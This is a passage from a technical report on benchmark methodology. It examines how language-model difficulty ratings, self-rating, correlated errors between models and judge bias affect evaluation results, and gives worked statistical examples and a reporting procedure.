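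Self-rating is legitimate when the aim is to predict the model's own failures. For example, a hospital might want to send a question to a doctor whenever its model is likely to get the answer wrong. A rating that reflected this model's particular weaknesses would then be better than a neutral one, even if other models or students didn't find the same questions hard. The evaluator should judge such ratings by how well they predict failures on new items. Li and colleagues' near-chance results suggest that the evidence that models can do this by rating difficulty is weak so far.

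Evaluators run into problems when they treat a model's ratings of its own test as facts about the items. They should report that the model solved "47% of the questions it rated hardest", rather than "47% of the hardest questions". If two models each rated their own test, evaluators also couldn't compare their scores on the hardest questions, because those questions would differ between the models.

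### Errors that models share

Using a different model as the rater may not fully avoid circularity, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
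|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company and about 8 points higher between models with the same base architecture. But models of average accuracy with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, so choosing a rater from another company removes only a small part of the overlap. Models from different companies can also be very similar. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

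More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, CAPA. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would give the same answer. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree 65.3% of the time by chance (64% on right answers and 1.3% on wrong ones). If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, where available.

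Both studies may overstate how much models have in common. Some wrong options attract nearly all models and people, so two unrelated models would choose the same wrong option more often than they would at random. When an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer also appear to make the same mistake. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they account for about an eighth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but half of those of a model that scores 90%. This might partly explain why agreement between models rises with their accuracy.

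Shared errors matter when one model marks another's answers, so excluding a judge's own answers is not enough to make it neutral. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

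Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially related models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Judges also underrated stronger models, because a judge rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

Neither study tested difficulty ratings. If the rater and the evaluated model overlook the same trap, the rater will probably call the item easy and the evaluated model will fail it, as in the second row of the self-rating example. But if both models saw the item in training, the rater may call it easy and the evaluated model will solve it, so the ratings will seem accurate.

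### GPT-4o's roles in ADeLe

GPT-4o is both ADeLe's rater and one of the evaluated models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions, and they provide enough data to check whether it affected their predictions.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the easiest of the 15 models to predict, both from the demand levels and with the two methods that used only the text of the questions. Its lead with the demand levels therefore may not mean that its ratings captured its own weaknesses. A better test is to change the rater. If the ratings did capture those weaknesses, GPT-4o's lead in predictability should shrink when another model does the rating. The table shows AUROCs on familiar tasks.

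| Evaluated model | Rated by GPT-4o | Rated by DeepSeek-V3 | Rated by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| o1 | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.812 |
| Weighted average of all 15 | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.803 |

GPT-4o's lead over the average was 0.043 with its own ratings, 0.041 with DeepSeek-V3's and 0.044 with Llama-3.1-8B's. Rating its own test made almost no difference to how predictable GPT-4o was. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings didn't favour the larger Llama model either. However, the comparison can't reveal mistakes that all three raters share, and it doesn't show whether self-rating changed GPT-4o's ability scores.

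Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the items on which its ratings differed from people's. The correlations averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, and they conclude that failures and rating differences are mostly unrelated. But the correlations ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for knowledge of applied science. With about 50 items per scale, chance alone should put about one of the 18 outside the range from −0.28 to 0.28. Five were outside it, so there may be links on some scales that cancel out in the average.

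GPT-4o's role in choosing the items is perhaps a bigger concern. It rated the accuracy of each answer key and the objectivity and clarity of each question, and Zhou and colleagues removed the 16% of initial items that received the lowest possible score on any of the three. GPT-4o would probably lose marks on items whose keys it rates as inaccurate, so removing them should raise its score. Humanity's Last Exam selected items in the opposite direction.

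Some of those keys were wrong. A researcher who checked 50 items with the lowest accuracy score agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6%, and could not tell for the other 62%. The size of any advantage to GPT-4o is therefore unknown.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy that keeps a model as the rater deals with all four routes.

| Remedy | Selection | Scaling | Self-rating | Shared ancestry |
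|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated rater | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Evaluated model left out of the fit | No | Yes | No | Only if its relatives are left out too |
| Fresh attempts | Removes luck only | Removes luck only | No | No |
| Items, scale and ratings fixed before testing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Difficulty measured from people's answers | Only if people's results also decide which items to keep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
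| Difficulty measured from other models after release | No | Yes | Yes | No |

To find an unrelated rater, an evaluator can measure similarity instead of relying on company names. Each candidate rater answers the 300 science questions, and the evaluator calculates its CAPA with the evaluated model. It makes more sense to choose the least similar of the raters that did well on items of known difficulty than the least similar model overall, because weak models make unusual mistakes and are usually poor raters.

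Leaving the evaluated model out of the fit has almost no downside, and Kordi and colleagues did this with the two models they used to check their estimates. The evaluator should also leave out models fine-tuned or distilled from the evaluated one, since they may fail on nearly the same items.

Fresh attempts are useful only if they are independent of the earlier ones. At a temperature of 0, a model will usually repeat its earlier answer, so a failure that came from bad luck will look like a stable gap. Sampling at a higher temperature or rewording the questions makes the fresh attempts more informative.

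An evaluator can record the item list, the rater, the prompt and the boundaries between levels before the evaluated model answers any items. The model's answers then can't affect which items the evaluator keeps or where they fall on the scale. This also stops the evaluator from trying several combinations of rater and prompt and reporting the one that gives the neatest decline in scores as difficulty or novelty rises. Recording these choices in advance does not help if the rater is the evaluated model or a closely related model.

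People's answers are the strongest remedy for circular ratings, but they measure difficulty for people and can't undo a filter that has already removed items. Results from models released later are cheaper and measure difficulty for models, but those models may share the evaluated model's mistakes. They may also have trained on the published items, so the evaluator would need to run the exposure tests described earlier as well.

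If a benchmark needs a filter, the evaluator can set aside a random sample of candidate items before applying it. The sample might contain 50 science questions. If two models differ by 30 points on the filtered set but score about the same on the sample, selection probably explains much of the difference. A sample of this size is too small to detect a gap of a few points.

An evaluator who has to use a rater related to the model being tested can repeat the check from ADeLe with a second rater from another family and several evaluated models. If the related rater predicts the related model's failures better than the second rater does, but predicts the other models' failures no better, shared weaknesses are the likely reason.

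## Using ratings to group items and report results

When an evaluator groups benchmark items by their ratings, rating errors can put items in the wrong group. The best ratings of the medical items correlated at 0.44 to 0.49 with examinees' results, and at that level nearly half of the items in the "hard" group don't belong there.

### How many items are in the wrong stratum

Suppose ratings of the 300 science questions correlate at 0.45 with true difficulty, and the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are related in a straight line). The evaluator calls the 100 highest-rated questions hard. The top third of a bell curve starts 0.43 standard deviations above the average, so with a correlation of r, the probability that a question is in the top third on both measures is:

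1/9 + ∫₀ʳ exp(−0.43² / (1 + t)) / (2π√(1 − t²)) dt

Chance alone would give 1/9. At r = 0.45, the integral adds 0.064, for a total of 0.175. Dividing by 1/3, the share of questions rated hard, gives 52%, so about 52 of the 100 questions rated hard are truly among the hardest third, compared with 33 by chance. Another 32 come from the middle third and 16 from the easiest.

The table shows the effect on the evaluated model's scores, assuming that the model solves 80% of all questions, 88% of questions of average difficulty, and 58% of questions one standard deviation harder.

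| Correlation | Truly hard items among the 100 rated hardest | Truly easy items among them | Score on the third rated easiest | Score on the third rated hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 46 | 22 | 86% | 73% |
| 0.45 | 52 | 16 | 89% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 10 | 92% | 66% |
| 0.80 | 72 | 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 98% | 54% |

Perfect ratings would show a gap of 44 points between the easiest and hardest thirds. At a correlation of 0.45, the gap is under 20 points, so the model looks much less sensitive to difficulty than it is. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation, so an evaluator who knows the correlation can divide the observed gap by it to estimate the true gap. But this magnifies the sampling error. With 100 questions per third, the observed gap has a 95% interval of about ±11 points and the corrected gap about ±24, even if the correlation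 is known exactly.

Misplaced items also obscure where models differ. If model A beats model B by 20 points on the third of items that are actually hardest and ties with it on the rest, A will lead by about 11 points in the group rated hard, 6 in the middle group and 3 in the easy group. The evaluator might conclude that A is slightly better at every level of difficulty.

These figures assume random errors, and real errors can be worse. Tabib and Deedar's data include 385 problems that LeetCode classes as hard. GPT-4o labelled 321 of them easy, 43 medium and 21 hard. Ranking the items can't correct this, because most have the same label.

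Ratings can also err in the most harmful direction, falling as items get harder. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet on average the models rated the problems containing it as easier. An evaluator who used such ratings would move problems into an easier stratum because of the same passage that made models more likely to fail them.

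### Strata made from pairwise comparisons

*SynthRL* shows how strata can look sound on average but fail on individual benchmarks. The researchers trained a model to answer maths questions about images, partly on harder versions of existing questions. They graded the training questions by how often the model solved them in 16 attempts. For the five test benchmarks, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge which of two questions was harder, comparing each question with 128 others from the same benchmark.

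They converted the Bradley-Terry scores to an Elo scale, as in chess, centred on 1,000. Questions at 950 or below counted as easy and those at 1,050 or above as hard. A 100-point difference means that the judge would rate the higher-scoring question harder 64% of the time, so an easy question near 950 and a hard one near 1,050 are not very different.

The table shows the accuracy of the model trained on the largest dataset and how much the added questions changed its accuracy in the hard stratum.

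| Benchmark | Easy | Medium | Hard | Change on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 66.0% | 46.7% | 48.3% | +0.8 |
| MathVision | 35.6% | 26.5% | 26.2% | −0.3 |
| MathVista | 86.6% | 75.3% | 57.0% | +2.1 |
| WeMath | 86.4% | 71.0% | 70.8% | +5.1 |
| DynaMath | 69.6% | 63.4% | 39.6% | +0.2 |

Average accuracy across the five benchmarks falls from 69% on easy questions to 57% on medium and 48% on hard ones. But on three of the benchmarks, accuracy is nearly the same for medium and hard questions, and on MathVerse all six models that the researchers trained did better on hard questions than on medium ones. One possible reason is that MathVerse has five versions of each problem, which put different amounts of the information in the text and the image. Gemini compared only one version of each problem, and the other four received the same rating.

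*SynthRL* concludes that the added questions help most on harder material, since scores rose by 1.7 points on medium questions and 1.6 on hard ones but fell by 0.5 on easy ones. However, nearly two-thirds of the gain on hard questions comes from WeMath, where medium and hard questions are equally difficult for the model. The results are therefore better evidence that training helped than that it helped most on harder questions.

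### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Even when items' difficulty ratings are accurate, a benchmark's total score depends on how many items it has at each level of difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (October 2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and treat the benchmark as a distribution over that scale. The evaluator may care about a different distribution, called the target. If two models tie on easy items and differ on hard ones, a benchmark of mostly easy items will show a smaller gap between them than a harder target would.

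They prove a limit on this distortion:

|difference on the benchmark − difference under the target| ≤ L × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which here is the average distance items would have to move along the scale to match the target. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. Suppose the gap grows steadily from 0 points on the easiest items to 20 on the hardest, so L is 0.20. If W is 0.164, the benchmark's estimate of the difference between the models can be off by at most 3.3 points, and if the difference under the target is larger than that, the benchmark must rank the models correctly. But if the whole 20-point gap opens within a tenth of the scale, L is 2 and the limit is 33 points, which is too large to guarantee a correct ranking.

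Sampling error adds to the limit. For 300 questions with one attempt at each, the version of the theorem that holds with 95% probability adds nearly 16 points. That addition falls to about 5.5 points with eight attempts per question.

When the evaluator has no particular target distribution, Sun and colleagues recommend a uniform one, with equal weight on every part of the scale. They prove that it is the only target that never understates the average difference between two models, wherever on the scale the difference lies. The result depends on the scale, though, because stretching one end would change which distribution counts as uniform.

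They applied this to 25 benchmarks in maths, coding, science, medicine, logic, instruction-following and agentic tasks. For the 21 non-agentic benchmarks, they ran 12 models, from SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) to Qwen3.5 (397 billion), with 4 to 32 attempts per item, and fitted a Rasch model with a bell-shaped prior on difficulty. For the four agentic benchmarks, they used published results for 15 to 66 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

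Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from a uniform distribution. ScienceQA was furthest at 0.178, followed by MATH-500 at 0.164 and MBPP+ at 0.163. The 0.10 threshold is easy to reach because the researchers set the ends of the scale at each benchmark's easiest and hardest items. On that scale, 500 difficulties in a perfect bell curve would be about 0.12 from uniform. The three MMLU-Pro subjects, at 0.114 to 0.125, are about as far from uniform as a bell curve, while ScienceQA and MATH-500 are clearly further.

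The researchers also looked for gaps in the scale, which are ranges of difficulty that contain no items. If a model improves only within a gap, the benchmark can't detect the improvement, however many times the model attempts the items. Eight benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. The largest was 0.217, on AMC23, which has only 40 items.

The fitted difficulties seem stable, since the new estimates had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 with the original ones when any one of the 12 models was removed. This is a weak test, though, because each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models.

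Replacing the fitted difficulties with a language model's ratings would change what W measures. Claude Opus 5's unadjusted percentile ratings for one medical examination averaged 25 instead of about 50, which puts them at least 0.25 from uniform. That is further from uniform than any of the 25 benchmarks, purely because the rater underestimates difficulty. Converting the ratings to ranks removes this problem but makes every benchmark uniform, so W is always 0. The ratings need to be calibrated against measured difficulties before W can be interpreted.

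Poor ratings also make it harder to move a benchmark towards a target difficulty. If ratings have a correlation of 0.45 with difficulty, keeping the third of the science questions rated hardest raises average difficulty by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 1.09 if the ratings were perfect. Sun and colleagues had a language model write new items to fill gaps. They estimated each item's difficulty by running the original models on it, with the models' abilities held fixed, rather than asking for a rating.

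### Sampling that works with poor ratings

Evaluators can safely use ratings to choose which items to run if they sample at random within each stratum and weight the share solved in each sample by that stratum's share of the benchmark. The estimated score is the sum of these weighted shares. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, explain that this estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the strata. Better predictions of which items the model will solve improve only its precision.

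The weights are needed to get an accurate score. In the example at the start of the report, the evaluator draws 20 questions from each of five strata, which contain 40, 85, 95, 55 and 25 questions. A plain average of the 100 results would be about 75%, because the sample contains too many of the hardest questions. With the weights, the expected score is the correct 80%.

However, drawing equally from each stratum gives a standard error of about 3.3 points here, the same as a simple random sample of 100. Drawing in proportion to stratum size would lower it to 3.0. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that proportional sampling is never less precise than simple random sampling, if we ignore a small correction for drawing without replacement.

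If the ratings correlate at 0.45 and the evaluator runs 30 questions from each third, stratifying lowers the variance by only about 4%, which is like running 94 questions instead of 90. Perfect ratings would make it like running 115. In tests on image classifiers, Fogliato and colleagues found gains ranging from none on one dataset to about tenfold on another, where predictions of the classifier's success were much better.

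*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) studies a related design in which a language model scores every essay and people score a sample to correct the model's errors. Stratifying the sample by the model's own scores does not bias the estimate. It improves precision most when the model's errors differ systematically between strata, for example if the model scores long essays too high and short ones too low.

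Picking "typical" items does not give the guarantee against bias that random sampling does. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a subset made by dividing questions into strata by Rasch difficulty and taking the question closest to each stratum's median. This may work well, but the selected question can be unrepresentative in other ways. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that elaborate selection matters less as subsets grow. With 500 MMLU questions, a specialised method and random sampling could both distinguish models 2 points apart.

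Weighting is less reliable when items are missing for reasons the evaluator did not control. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) reports that rewriting prompts in different styles fails more often at some difficulty levels than at others. It restores the original mix by weighting strata based on models' measured performance. Ratings would be a poor substitute for measured performance. If half of the truly hardest third of the science questions went missing, the evaluated model's score would rise from 80% to about 85%, and weighting by ratings with a correlation of 0.45 would still leave it at nearly 85%.

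The validity that ratings need therefore depends on the use:

| Use | What the ratings must do | Result if they are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling within strata, with weights | Nothing | No bias, but little gain in precision |
| Correcting for missing items | Capture why the items are missing | Most of the bias remains |
| Changing a benchmark's mix of difficulty | Track difficulty on average | The mix changes less than intended |
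| Claiming that a model fails on hard items | Put mostly hard items in the hard stratum | The claim is unsupported |

### Ratings as a starting point for IRT

Traditional IRT calibration often needs hundreds of answers per item, according to *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026). When an item has only a few answers, a rating can serve as a prior that supplies some of the missing information. Xiong and colleagues trace this idea to Robert Mislevy's 1988 work, and suggest using difficulty predictions this way when they are too weak to replace answers.

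A prior based on ratings starts each new item at its predicted difficulty, rather than at the average as an ordinary prior does, and the answers then adjust the estimate. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on the Rasch scale and correlate at r with the ratings, an item rated z standard deviations above average gets a prior mean of r × z and a variance of 1 − r².

Suppose r is 0.45 and three of four models with ability 0 fail an item. The estimated difficulty is 0.71 if the rater placed the item one standard deviation above average and 0.19 if one standard deviation below. If 30 of 40 such models fail, the estimates are 1.01 and 0.89, so the rating hardly matters.

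A rating of this quality contributes about as much information as one more model's answer. A rating with a correlation of 0.70 is worth about four answers, and one with a correlation of 0.90 is worth about 17. Using ratings as a prior is therefore most useful for items that are expensive to run, such as agentic tasks that take hours. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) trains a model to predict difficulty from a question's text, so the cost of calibration no longer grows with the number of questions.

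An overconfident prior can keep the difficulty estimates too close to the ratings, for example if the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.90 when the real one is 0.45. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026), which uses language models to supply priors for questionnaires, warns that narrow priors can give misleading signals when they conflict with the data, and recommends checking that the two agree. The evaluator also can't use difficulties estimated this way to validate the ratings, because those estimates already depend on the ratings.

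### A worked procedure

Here is how an evaluator might report results by difficulty for the 300 science questions. The numbers are invented.

1. **State the target.** The evaluator wants to know how the evaluated model does on the questions that other current models find hardest, and names 40 models to represent them. None is a relative of the evaluated model. Running all 40 on every question would take 12,000 calls. If that is affordable, the evaluator should do it and group the questions by measured difficulty, without any ratings.

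2. **Measure a random subset.** The evaluator can afford to run the 40 models on only 60 questions, and checks those questions' answer keys first.

3. **Test several raters.** Three raters from different families rate all 300 questions. On the 60 measured ones, their correlations with difficulty are 0.62, 0.55 and 0.31. The 95% intervals for the first two are 0.43 to 0.76 and 0.34 to 0.71, so the evaluator can't tell which is better and averages their ranks. Before seeing the correlations, the evaluator had decided to drop any rater below 0.40.

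4. **Fix the cut points.** The evaluator divides the averaged ranking into thirds and records the groups before the evaluated model answers anything. In the measured subset, 12 of the 20 questions in the top-rated third are truly among the hardest 20. That is 60%, with an interval from 39% to 78%.

5. **Report the scores with their uncertainty.** The evaluated model solves 92%, 82% and 66% of the three groups. The interval for the last is about 57% to 75%, and the gap between the first and last is 26 points, give or take 11.

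6. **Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices.** The gap is 21 points with one rater alone and 24 with the other, and 29 when the evaluator compares the top and bottom quarters instead of thirds.

The report can state that the model solved 66% of the questions rated hardest and 92% of those rated easiest. It can add that about 60% of the questions rated hardest in the measured subset belonged in that group, so the true gap is probably larger. It should not state that the model solves 66% of hard questions.

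The evaluator should also decide in advance when to abandon the strata and report one overall score. One good reason to do so is that, for most of the 40 other models, scores on the measured questions don't fall from group to group. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, labels based on the number of reasoning steps predicted difficulty for only three of twelve models. The paper reports that result, which is more useful than presenting scores for "hard" items that were not harder for most of the models.

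If the evaluated model's own scores don't fall as difficulty rises, that is a weaker reason to drop the difficulty strata. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) grouped medical questions into strata using difficulties fitted to models' answers, and four models' scores still did not fall steadily from one stratum to the next. Such a pattern may be real behavior of the model, and dropping the strata whenever it appears would hide it.

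Strata can also stop being useful when models solve nearly every item. *PerfArena* (2026) reports results for 13 models on 99 LeetCode problems, 33 at each of the site's three difficulty levels, in seven programming languages. Eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved at least 90% at every level. Only the two weakest dropped noticeably on hard problems, GPT-5.4 mini from 99% to 73% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 99% to 87%. Grouping by topic separated the models better, with scores on number theory ranging from 24% to 90%. For most of these models, an overall score and a breakdown by topic would be more informative than a breakdown by difficulty.
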